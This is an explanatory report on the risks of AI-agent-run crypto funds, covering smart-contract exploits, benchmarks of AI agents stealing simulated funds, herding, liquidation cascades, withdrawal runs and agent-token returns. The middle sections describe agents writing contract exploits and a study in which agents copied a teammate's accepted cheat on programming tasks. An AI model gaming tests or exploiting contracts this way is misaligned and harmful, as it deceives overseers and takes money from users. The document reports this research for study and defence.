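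*new shares = deposit × (existing shares + 1,000) ÷ (existing assets + 1), rounded down*

In the example, the attacker's first unit now buys 1,000 units of shares, and the agent's 10,000 tokens buy 1,999. The virtual shares absorb about half the attacker's gift of 10,000 tokens. The attacker gets back only 5,001 of those tokens, a loss of nearly 5,000. The agent's holding is worth 9,997.5 tokens, so it still loses 2.5.

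### Which failures cost the most

Flawed contracts cause most crypto thefts but only a small share of the losses. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counted more hacks in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier six-month period, and most of them exploited contract code. Total losses stayed below $1 billion, and most came in April from stolen keys and attacks on the systems around the contracts. Immunefi puts the half-year's losses at roughly $972 million. The Binance theft in October was about six and a half times as large.

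These totals depend on how analysts value the stolen tokens. The security company BlockSec puts the loss at Echo at about $76.7 million, the face value of the 1,000 unbacked eBTC. But the attacker got about $867,000 in real assets, and Echo destroyed the remaining eBTC.

Code flaws probably matter more to agent-run funds than their share of the losses suggests. The typical attack in Huang and colleagues' collection earned $49,000, while a few very large ones raised the average to $2.1 million. A team that spends months infiltrating a company would have little interest in a vault as small as Theoriq's AlphaVault, but someone running an automated search for flawed code could still find it worth attacking.

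### AI agents that search for flaws

In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes that included Anthropic's fellowship, measured how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They built a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received the contract's code, its balances, a simulated copy of the blockchain and a million units of play money. To succeed, it had to gain at least 0.1 ETH (or 0.1 BNB, depending on the blockchain) within an hour.

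Together, ten models with eight attempts each exploited 207 of the contracts for $550.1 million in simulated money. They may have read about many of these attacks in training, so the 34 contracts attacked after the models' training data ended are a better test. The three strongest models exploited 19 of those for $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

The team then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recent token contracts on 3 October 2025 to look for unreported flaws. Both models found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. One contract had a function meant to estimate a user's rewards, but each call also credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for a token's creator, but anyone could claim the fees if the creator hadn't named a recipient.

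GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of only $218. But the cost should fall. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical amount of text a model processed per successful exploit dropped by 70%. The same reduction would cut GPT-5's cost per flaw from $1,738 to about $520, making much smaller contracts worth attacking.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) tests newer models on flaws that human auditors had found in earlier reviews. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Finding the flaws was harder, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best detection score as 45.6%. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) found errors in the benchmark, including at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that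 attackers couldn't exploit in practice.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried the agents on 22 thefts that had taken place after the models' release. The results for the three 2026 benchmarks vary widely with the task:

| Test | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Exploit known flaws on a clean test blockchain | 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, March | Find the flaw behind a new theft | 65% |
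| Peng and colleagues, March | Carry out the theft without hints | 0% (110 combinations of agent and theft) |
| Huang and colleagues, June | Find the flaw behind a past theft | 37.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, June | Exploit it, knowing its type and location | 43.7% |

Peng and colleagues' result of zero is weak evidence of safety. Their agents had to look up the blockchain's state and obtain the necessary tokens themselves, but an attacker could write ordinary software to do that preparation. When Xiao and colleagues gave their agents the relevant data, plenty of money and eight attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 newest contracts.

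Huang and colleagues' 43.7% is the average share of the original attacker's profit that the agent reproduced, with each case capped at 100%. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated money from 200 contracts at a cost of $2.39 per contract. Many of the original thefts were public before the model was trained, which may have helped it. But the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5.5.

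Real attackers also appear to use AI. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports on two thefts in April that together took almost $600 million. TRM Labs believes that the attackers, probably linked to North Korea, used AI to choose targets and design the exploits. Based on the dates and amounts, one of the two was almost certainly the theft of about $285 million from the exchange Drift on 1 April. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* attributes that theft to social engineering, not a flaw in the contract, so if AI helped, it did not do so by finding a bug. The attackers posed as a trading firm and met Drift's contributors in person.

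### Can defenders use the same tools?

Defenders can spend less than attackers because they know which contracts they care about. An attacker may have to search thousands of contracts to find one worth exploiting, while a fund can check a contract for a few dollars before the agent deposits anything.

A scan that finds nothing provides only modest reassurance. In Peng and colleagues' tests on the EVMbench data, the best agent found 47.5% of the flaws. If 2% of contracts have a serious flaw and a scan detects 47.5% of those flaws, a contract that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of having one. A second scan with the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes stop after reporting one problem, while an auditor needs to find them all.

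Human hints raised an agent's exploit score on EVMbench from 65.2% to 95.7%. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend using agents to search for common mistakes and having human auditors handle the project's unusual rules and the false alarms.

Repairing a flaw is harder than finding it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 produced a working repair for only 23.4% of the contracts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% both blocked it and left the contract working for legitimate users. Only 153 of the 541 contracts used the design that lets an administrator replace the code. The developers of the other 388 could not have installed a repair and could only have asked users to move their money to a new contract.

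Attackers have a lasting advantage with older contracts because the code stays public and unchanged, so they can use each new model to look for flaws that earlier models and auditors missed. A fund should therefore rescan the contracts it uses whenever a stronger model comes out, and withdraw its money from any contract with a serious flaw.

It can also be hard to warn a contract's owners about a flaw. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that they may be anonymous and have no channel for reports. Xiao and colleagues had this problem with both of the new flaws they found. The first contract's developer didn't reply, and a volunteer eventually rescued the money. The researchers found no way to contact the second developer, and a real attacker used that flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

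Automated monitoring watches the blockchain for suspicious activity and can pause a vault or withdraw its money. It has to act fast, since the attackers at Drift needed only twelve minutes. Monitoring may have no time to respond to a theft that takes a single transaction, such as the flash-loan attack on the lending contract. It works best with a limit on how fast money can leave.

Security expert Bruce Schneier objects to the whole approach in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), arguing that "a human process is actually a security feature", which smart contracts remove. The Wasabi theft supports this, because even a short waiting period would have given people a chance to stop the malicious change. But Drift's attackers succeeded by deceiving people, so a human check also needs limits on what one person can approve.

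### What a proof of the code leaves out

In formal verification, an auditor states a property, such as "nobody can withdraw more than their shares are worth", and uses software to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input, not just the ones a test tries. For a vault contract, such proofs can rule out whole classes of coding errors.

The proof covers only the stated property. A vault vulnerable to share inflation can still follow its formula exactly, so a proof that it does so would succeed. To expose the attack, the auditor would have to think of a different property and try to prove it, for example that a depositor who immediately withdraws gets back nearly everything.

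A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code. For example, it assumes the reported price is correct, so a lending contract that correctly lends 75% of its collateral's reported value can still lose $1.17 million if that price is wrong. A proof about the vault doesn't cover the exchange where the agent trades or the tokens it buys unless the auditor includes their code. If an administrator replaces the code, the old proof no longer applies.

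Administrator rights are another gap. Echo's contract allowed an account with minting rights to create tokens, and the attacker used the administrator's key to grant themselves those rights. Every step was valid under the contract's rules. A proof could help if the property being proved also limited the administrator, for instance by capping how many tokens anyone can create in a day.

A proof that the vault's code is correct doesn't cover the agent's judgement either. The agent could spend half the vault's funds on a worthless memecoin at the market price without violating any property the auditor proved.

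## What happens when many agents and borrowers act at once?

A fund with sound contracts and a careful agent can still lose money because many other traders sell at the same moment. Economists call it herding when many traders make the same trade at about the same time because they react to the same signals or to each other. AI agents can herd without exchanging messages.

### How agents coordinate without communicating

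The agents in DX Terminal Pro used the same model and prompt template and read the same market data. The template that Barton and colleagues published included each token's recent price changes, trading volume and net flow (purchases minus sales).

Each trade changes the data that the next agent reads. Suppose 180 agents are watching the earlier pool of $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 TOK, and each can spend $1,000. Ignoring fees:

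1. Twenty agents buy for reasons of their own, and the price rises from $1.00 to $1.04.
2. The next prompts show a 4% rise and a net inflow of $20,000. This persuades another 60 agents to buy, and the price reaches $1.17.
3. The prompts now show a 17% rise and an inflow of $80,000. The last 100 agents buy, taking the price to $1.39.
4. Nobody is left to buy, and the agents sell in the order in which they bought.

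| Group | Spent | Average price paid | Received on selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 agents | $20,000 | $1.02 | $26,685 |
| Next 60 | $60,000 | $1.10 | $68,165 |
| Last 100 | $100,000 | $1.27 | $85,150 |

The last group loses $14,850, exactly what the other two gain. After the first step, the agents were reacting only to each other's purchases. The owners' limits would not have helped, because each limit applies to one vault at a time, and a $1,000 purchase moves this pool's price by just 0.2%.

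Selling can feed on itself in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a simple formula for the total effect. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by a further *κ*%, then

*total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)*

With *κ* = 0.5, a 4% fall leads to further falls of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, for a total of 8%. With *κ* = 0.8, the total is 20%. If *κ* reaches 1, the falls never get smaller in this formula.

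### The cascades in DX Terminal Pro

On the third day of the event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. This was very unusual, since the event averaged only about 600 on-chain actions an hour across all tokens. If each vault spent the event's average of $67, together they spent about $103,000, enough to push TOK from $1 to $1.22.

Agents also sold together. In the largest cascade, they made 438 sales of the token POOPCOIN, a median of 9.5 seconds apart. By comparison, if half of all actions were sales, spread evenly over time and across the 12 tokens, each token would have had one sale about every two and a half minutes.

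Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. This count is weaker evidence of herding than the two large episodes, because some of the cascades may have been ordinary busy trading. On the same assumptions, the average was about four sales per token every ten minutes, but trading became more concentrated as the event eliminated tokens. With six tokens left, the average would have been about eight, and agents acting independently would have reached ten sales in roughly a third of all ten-minute periods.

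Barton and colleagues found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this disagreement to the owners' different settings and strategies and the vaults' different holdings. However, a window counts as two-sided even if only one trade goes the other way, so at the pace of the POOPCOIN cascade, a window with about 30 sales and one purchase would qualify. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents bought and sold, which the price depends on.

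The study doesn't show how much of the herding came from the shared model. Barton and colleagues think the common model, prompt and data probably amplified it, but people also rush into whatever is attracting attention. In the team's earlier play-money simulation, most new tokens failed and a few got nearly all the attention, much as on the memecoin site PumpFun. Replaying the same market with several different models would help separate the causes, although different models can share habits, such as the preference for animal names.

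### Do AI agents herd more than people?

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found mixed evidence on whether agents herd. In Federal Reserve experiments, agents built on language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. But in a simulated market with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread until it produced bubbles. None of the studies in the survey applied a standard measure of herding to live agent trading. One such measure compares the share of traders buying an asset with the share expected by chance, which avoids the problem with a fixed threshold of ten vaults. Anyone could calculate this measure for DX Terminal Pro because its trades are public.

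Better models may make agents more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and De Simone, 2026) found that leading models made correlated trades in a simulated market, and that the correlation was stronger among more capable models. Having more agents reduced the market's risk when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a danger when they all received the same misinformation.

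Adding more agents does little to dilute a shared mistake. Kohli expresses this as the number of independent investors that would produce the same variation in total demand:

*effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)*

With an average correlation of 0.5, 3,454 agents count as two independent investors. Kohli arrives at a similar figure, about two, for AI financial advice, based on the market shares of today's consumer chatbots.

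### When agents can read each other's work

The agents in DX Terminal Pro saw only the effects of each other's trades, but some systems let agents read a shared log. Vaid tested agents on programming tasks, not trading, and found that they mostly copied a cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid also used programming tasks to test how cheating spreads through larger groups.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after seeing this, and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated three rounds later instead of 30%.

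Warnings worked much less well when the log marked the cheat as accepted. In smaller teams, 82% of agents then cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the log didn't label the cheat. Although nobody has tested this, a fund's log could have a similar effect if it marks a trade as a success because the trade settled, even when the trade broke the owner's instructions.

The spread was not inevitable. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

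### A simulation of synchronised selling

Kohli's simulation, published in October 2026, models AI agents that manage savings for many clients. Each agent assesses the market, chooses investments, checks their risk and trades. Half the agents sell when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve their risky investments after a 15% loss. The simulation uses daily share returns for 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022.

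The main measure is the agent-caused five-day fall that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the fall with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

These falls did not get larger when more clients relied on the same AI provider. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, which moves money within the market, whereas the risk rules make agents sell everything at once. Concentration did matter when a single provider received false information. The error lowered the market by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

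Kohli proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate without seeing any client's account:

*index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q ÷ (1 − κ)*

*Y* measures how strongly trades move prices, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, and *q* is the typical daily swing in the agents' net trading, as a share of market volume. With *Y* = 1, *σ* = 1%, *q* = 4% and *κ* = 0, the index is 20. If *q* quadruples to 16%, the index doubles to 40.

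To test the index, Kohli calculated it from the first half of each of 240 simulated markets and used it to forecast severe agent-caused falls in the second half. In the 80 markets set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for provider concentration. The forecasts were rough, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the typical fall was 0.87%. Leaving *κ* out of the index did not change their accuracy.

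Kohli also tested several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in severe agent-caused falls |
|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten AI providers | about 0% |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Cap the agents' total daily trading once it passes a trigger | −35% |
| Give agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
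| Combine the last three | −63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, and the remedy reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points. But in a replay of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final low slightly less deep.

The lesson most likely to carry over to blockchain funds is to stop agents from following identical rules at the same time. A company that runs thousands of vaults could give them different loss limits and stagger their trades. But no one can require this of unrelated vaults on an open blockchain, and spreading a sale over five days is impractical for a volatile memecoin.

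The simulation's percentages don't carry over to crypto markets. Its agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models, and its market has a circuit breaker that a public blockchain lacks. It also assumes that quadrupling a sale only doubles the fall in price, which helps cascades fade. In the TOK pool, quadrupling a sale from 10,000 to 40,000 TOK increases the fall from 2.0% to 7.5%. When Kohli made price impact proportional to the size of the sale and gave every agent the risk rules, the severe fall rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share grew from 5% to 20%. The simulation also leaves out forced sales by borrowers, which are common in crypto markets.

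### How one forced sale causes the next

On a lending protocol, a borrower pledges tokens as collateral. If their value falls too far, anyone may repay the debt and take collateral worth somewhat more, a process called liquidation. Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, give the price at which this becomes possible:

*liquidation price = debt ÷ (threshold × tokens pledged)*

Suppose three vaults have each pledged 60,000 TOK, with a threshold of 80%. Vault A owes $45,600, so its liquidation price is $0.95. Vault B owes $43,200 and vault C owes $38,400, which gives liquidation prices of $0.90 and $0.80. The person who repays a debt receives TOK worth 10% more than the debt and sells it into the pool. Ignoring fees, an unrelated sale of about 26,000 TOK is enough to liquidate all three:

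| Sale | TOK sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated trader | 25,978 | $0.95 |
| Collateral from vault A | 52,800 | $0.86 |
| Collateral from vault B | 55,302 | $0.78 |
| Collateral from vault C | 54,326 | $0.71 |

The 5% fall has become a 29% fall. If the price later returns to $1, the vaults don't get back the tokens they lost. A vault that owed only $30,000 would have had a liquidation price of $0.625 and avoided liquidation, so borrowing less is the simplest protection. An agent that waits until the price is falling and then sells tokens to repay its loan adds to the fall.

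Liquidation can also fail. With a 10% bonus, it is profitable only if the liquidator can sell the collateral at a discount of less than 9.1% to the protocol's price. If the pool is too small to allow that, nobody liquidates the loan, and the lenders may end up with collateral worth less than the debt.

### October 2025

The largest wave of forced sales in crypto began on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that bitcoin fell by more than 14% and that traders' forced liquidations reached $19 billion. On the exchange Binance, the price of ATOM, a smaller token, briefly dropped from $4 to $0.001, so an agent that relied only on Binance's price would have recorded an almost total loss.

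Most of these positions were leveraged futures, where a trader puts down a small deposit to control a much larger position. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains how a common margin system made the spiral worse. Traders could use their whole portfolio as security, which let them take larger positions in calm markets but exposed all of it to losses on its weakest assets in a crash. Some traders also couldn't reduce their risk because exchanges' interfaces had frozen.

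The crash also hurt traders who had bet correctly. When an exchange can't close losing positions at a good enough price, it may use autodeleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes as a last resort that passes losses to winning traders under a published rule. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), the exchange Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, leaving a deficit of $304.5 million. Under its rule, Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders, more than twice the deficit.

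A fund that owns 100 ETH might hedge with a futures position that gains when ETH falls, so that its gains and losses roughly cancel out. If the exchange closes the futures position halfway through a crash, the fund bears the rest of the fall.

Borrowed money, falling prices and fixed rules can explain these events without AI. There may also be little warning. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) examines seven crashes and reports that two, including the one in October 2025, lacked "critical slowing down", a statistical pattern in prices that can precede a sudden change.

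### How Stream Finance's loss reached people who never used it

In early November 2025, Stream Finance (2025), which issued a dollar-linked token called xUSD, announced that an outside manager had lost about $93 million of Stream's assets. It suspended all deposits and withdrawals. According to DL News' *Stream Finance founders sue business partner*, the founders allege in a lawsuit that the manager used the money to cover a personal loss after the crash on 10 October. If this is true, the October cascade led directly to the November one through a person's decision, not an AI agent's.

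A fund that holds another fund's token takes on part of its losses:

*share of the fund lost = share held in the token × fall in the token's price*

If fund B has 40% of its money in a token that falls by 80%, it loses 32%. If fund C has half its money in fund B, it loses 16%, even though it never bought the token. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) warns that vaults which invest in other vaults can also create circular dependencies. Coinspeaker's *Stream Finance Freezes Withdrawals After $93M Loss Amid Fraud Concerns* reports that another project, Elixir, had lent Stream $68 million. That loan made up 65% of the backing for Elixir's own dollar-linked token, deUSD.

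Li and Xu put the total cost of xUSD's collapse at $256.4 million. People who had deposited money in lending markets that accepted xUSD as collateral bore $229.3 million of that. The token's price fell from a book value of about $1.27 to $0.06, but some of these markets continued to value it at a fixed price.

A fixed price protects borrowers from brief market swings. But like an average price that lags behind the market, it also lets people borrow more than their collateral is worth and never repay. Most of the borrowing against xUSD came about differently. In the case Li and Xu traced most closely, one address linked to the protocol borrowed $32.0 million against newly created xUSD before the price fell.

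The damage can also reach markets that never accepted the failed token. If a vault has money stuck in a damaged market, it pays withdrawals from its healthy ones until they too run out of cash. Interest rates for borrowers there then rise sharply, and reached 800% a year in some markets that Li and Xu studied. An agent that looks only for the highest yield might respond by depositing more money. It may never receive the displayed interest, since Li and Xu found $1.21 billion of interest on the books of failed markets that no borrower is likely to pay.

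Funds can check much of this exposure beforehand because the limits are public. Before a dollar-linked token called USR collapsed in March 2026, one vault held $118.9 million and could place at most $25.0 million in markets that fixed USR's price at $1. A depositor could therefore have calculated a maximum exposure of 21%. The actual loss was 1.4%. This calculation covers only money already available to the damaged markets. In the Stream collapse, Li and Xu's formula allowed for $3.76 million of borrowing, but actual borrowing was $33.3 million because another $26.3 million in deposits arrived during the collapse.

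## Who gains and who loses among the people who put money in?

Two people who put the same amount into the same vault can get very different returns, depending on when they join, when they leave and how the vault values its assets in between. People who buy an agent's token instead of a share in a vault can lose money even while the agent's treasury grows.

### The advantage of leaving first

Suppose a vault has issued 1,000 shares and holds $500,000 in cash and 500,000 TOK. At the market price of $1 per TOK, its assets are worth $1,000,000, so the contract pays $1,000 for each share. The owners of 500 shares withdraw, and the vault pays them with all of its cash. The vault now holds only the TOK, which would sell for $333,333 in the earlier pool, or $667 for each of the 500 remaining shares.

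If the vault had sold everything and divided the money equally, each share would have brought $833. The people who left therefore gained $167 a share at the expense of those who stayed. The damage grows with every withdrawal:

| Shares already withdrawn at $1,000 | Cash left | What each remaining share would bring in a full sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $833 |
| 250 | $250,000 | $778 |
| 400 | $100,000 | $722 |
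| 500 | $0 | $667 |

A run can start without any bad news about TOK. If nobody withdraws and TOK stays at $1, the share price stays at $1,000. But a depositor who expects others to withdraw does better by withdrawing before they do, and the others can make the same calculation, as in a bank run.

The contract's share price stays at $1,000 until the vault's cash is gone, so at first it doesn't warn investors. To pay for the next 100 shares, the vault has to sell 111,111 TOK, which lowers the pool's price to $0.81. The contract's price for the remaining 400 shares then falls to $787.50 each, although selling the rest of the TOK immediately would bring only $583 a share.

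Anyone can watch a vault's cash run down on a public blockchain, and a depositor's own software can withdraw within seconds. The people who run the agent may learn of a loss even earlier.

### Withdrawal rules

One solution is cautious valuation, in which the contract pays leavers what their shares would bring if the vault sold everything. Each of the 500 leavers then gets $833, and so does everyone who stays. This removes the reason to rush to withdraw, but it is harsh on someone who withdraws a single share in a quiet week, because the vault holds back $167 even though it could pay that person from its cash without selling any TOK.

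An exit fee that stays in the vault has a similar effect. In this example, a flat fee would have to be 16.7% to remove the early leavers' advantage completely. A 1% fee would leave them with $990 and the others with $677. A fairer version charges leavers only for the cost of selling their own portion of the TOK. This fee would be 10% if half the shares left together, but only 0.025% for a single share. To set it, the contract has to add up withdrawals over a period, since otherwise a large holder could pay less by leaving in small steps.

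A withdrawal queue collects requests, sells assets and then pays everyone in the group the same price. Here the vault would sell half its TOK for $200,000 and add half its cash, which comes to $900 for each departing share. The queue must set the price after the sale, because if it fixes the price at $1,000 at the time of the request and pays people in order of arrival, the first in line still have the advantage. Waiting can also cost investors money in a volatile market.

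With payment in kind, investors who leave receive a fraction of each asset instead of cash. The holder of one share would get $500 and 500 TOK, so the contract doesn't need a price for TOK. But those who leave may instead race to sell their TOK in the liquidity pool. The first to sell ends up with almost $1,000 in total and the last with about $820. A vault also can't easily split a loan or a futures position into a thousand pieces.

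The following results assume that half the shares leave and that the vault then sells the rest of its TOK:

| Rule | Each share that leaves | Each share that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the market value in cash | $1,000 | $667 |
| The same, with a 1% exit fee | $990 | $677 |
| Pay the full-sale value, or charge a 16.7% fee | $833 | $833 |
| Queue, selling half the TOK before paying | $900 | $767 |
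| Payment in kind, with leavers selling at once | $900 on average | $767 |

In the last two rows, those who stay would also get $900 if TOK's price returned to $1 before the vault sold. The best rule therefore depends on the assets. A queue suits a fund whose tokens also trade elsewhere, because arbitrage will probably restore the price. For a memecoin that trades in only one pool, paying the full-sale value is safer.

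A vault should not use the cautious value for new deposits. If a newcomer paid $500,000 at $833 a share, they would receive 600 shares worth $562,500 at market prices, and the extra $62,500 would come from the existing members. The vault therefore needs a higher price for joining than for leaving, which also discourages people from moving in and out quickly.

Valuation also affects managers' pay. In the earlier example, a fund raised its own net asset value by $115,000 when it bought more TOK. A manager with a 20% performance fee would collect $23,000 for that gain, even though nobody could turn it into cash. A common safeguard, the high-water mark, allows the fee only on profits above the fund's previous peak. It wouldn't help here, because the inflated value would be a new peak.

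### Who profits from an outdated price

If the vault's recorded price is too high, people who leave take money from those who stay:

*amount taken = shares withdrawn × (recorded share price − true share price)*

Suppose the vault values TOK at its average price over the past hour. In the earlier example, that average was still $0.75 half an hour after TOK had fallen to $0.50. The contract then pays $875 for a share that is worth $750 at current prices. If the owners of 100 shares withdraw, they take $12,500 too much, and the other 900 shares lose about $14 each.

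When the price rises, newcomers gain instead. If TOK doubles to $2, the average price after half an hour is $1.50, so shares cost $1,250 when they are worth $1,500. Someone who deposits $125,000 gets 100 shares, which are worth $147,727 once the average catches up. That $22,727 gain comes from the existing investors, who bore the risk that TOK would fall. The newcomer bought after the rise, at a known discount. A program that monitors the gap between the average and the current price can repeat this after every large price move.

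One remedy is to accept requests now but carry them out at a price the contract records later, so nobody knows in advance whether it will favour them. Another is to charge newcomers the higher of the current and average prices and pay leavers the lower. This would have stopped both transfers in the example. It also protects against someone who briefly manipulates the pool's price, though honest depositors pay slightly too much or receive slightly too little whenever the two prices differ.

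### Treasuries in profit, token holders at a loss

Shares give their owners a claim on the vault, but agent tokens often don't. In the largest study of agent tokens' results, Yu and colleagues examined 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens. At the end of February 2026, these holders were down $191.7 million in total, counting both realised results and unsold tokens. The 11 Solana treasuries in the study had gained $34.3 million on paper.

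The agent tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices, with a range of 88% to 99%. Solana's own currency, SOL, fell by 54% from peak to low during the study period. Someone who invested $100 at the peak would have had $46 left in SOL at its low, but about $7 in an average agent token.

A few wallets did extremely well. About 28% of all wallets made a profit, and the top 1% of these took 81.4% of the gains. That is 2,590 wallets with $1.81 billion between them, or about $700,000 each. Another 62% of wallets lost money and the rest came out exactly even. Most losses were small, since the median result for each project lay between a loss of $30 and zero. (The paper says that the median was negative on every platform, but for two projects its own table gives exactly zero.)

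The total loss depends heavily on a single project. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets gives:

| Project | Wallets | Combined result | Share of wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | 26.1% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | 23.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | 6.2% |
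| The other seven | 81,642 | −$53.9 million | 4.3% to 27.5% |

Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but 87% of the net loss, and one of its wallets lost $56.7 million. Without it, the holders' combined loss would have been about $26 million instead of $191.7 million. The finding that most wallets lost money is therefore more reliable than the total.

The method adds further uncertainty. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance. They counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale, and matched sales with the oldest purchases first. This misses trades that cancel out within a day and treats free tokens as purchases. If a founder received a million free tokens at a price of $1 and the price fell to $0.07, the method would record a loss of $930,000, although the founder had gained tokens worth $70,000. Some of the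 largest losses could be of this kind. A wallet also doesn't necessarily represent one person, because one person can have many wallets and an exchange's wallet can hold tokens for thousands of customers.

The paper also gives two figures for the holders' combined gains at their peak, $3.85 billion in one place and $2.4 billion in others, without explaining the difference. These gains were mostly unrealized.

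Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Their figures make the industry look bad, so these ties matter more for their conclusion that the losses are signs of an immature market and not of an inherently flawed model. One cycle of rising and falling prices isn't enough to show whether that conclusion is right.

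### Why a token's price can ignore the treasury

A share in a vault stays close to the value of the assets behind it if people can create and redeem shares at that value. If a share with $1 of assets trades at $0.80, a trader can buy it, redeem it and make $0.20. If it trades at $1.20, a trader can deposit $1, receive a new share and sell it. Both trades push the price back towards $1. (Fees, delays and hard-to-sell assets weaken this effect.)

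Nothing forces the price of a token without these rights towards the treasury's value. Axelrod's tokens had a peak market value of $22.7 million, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. Even if the agent had doubled the treasury's money, the profit would have equalled 0.01% of the tokens' peak value. By comparison, listed companies that hold cryptocurrency typically trade at one to three times the value of their assets.

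The timing also suggests that enthusiasm rather than trading results moved token prices. Most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other around the start of 2025, and nearly all the treasuries peaked later. Treasuries and token holders often had opposite results. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its token holders gained overall, whereas at ai16z and Aiccelerate DAO the treasuries gained and the holders lost overall. At Zerebro, both gained.

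Yu and colleagues list several ways to connect the two, including redemption at net asset value, regular payments to holders and using profits to buy back tokens. Redemption connects them most strongly, but it makes the token something like a vault share and creates the risk of a run. A buyback supports the price only while the agent has profits to spend. Platforms have less reason to make such changes if they earn fees on every trade, whether or not holders make money.

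### Contests with real money

Even perfect rules for sharing the results can't help depositors if the agent trades badly. The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 4 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, they could trade six cryptocurrencies and choose between betting on a rise, betting on a fall, holding and closing a position. All six received the same instructions and market data, with no news, and could use leverage of up to 20 times. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contests, gives these returns:

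| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

The six accounts together lost 28% of their money, and costs were a large part of the loss. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, nearly a quarter of its total loss. Qwen made only 43 trades but paid more, $1,654, because its positions were so large.

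The season had no bitcoin benchmark for the same dates, but four of the six models did worse than cash. It was also too short to show skill. If an account's value typically moves 5% a day, chance alone would typically move it about 21% (5% × √17) over 17 days, so luck could easily explain Qwen's 22% gain.

The next contest, in late 2025, used tokens that track US technology stocks. Eight models traded under four sets of rules for about two weeks, with $10,000 for each pairing of model and rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026), in an article republished from Bloomberg, reports that the $320,000 portfolio lost about a third of its value and that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% with 158 trades under rules that let it see its rivals' results. Qwen, which had won the first season, overtraded under the same rules, making 1,418 trades.

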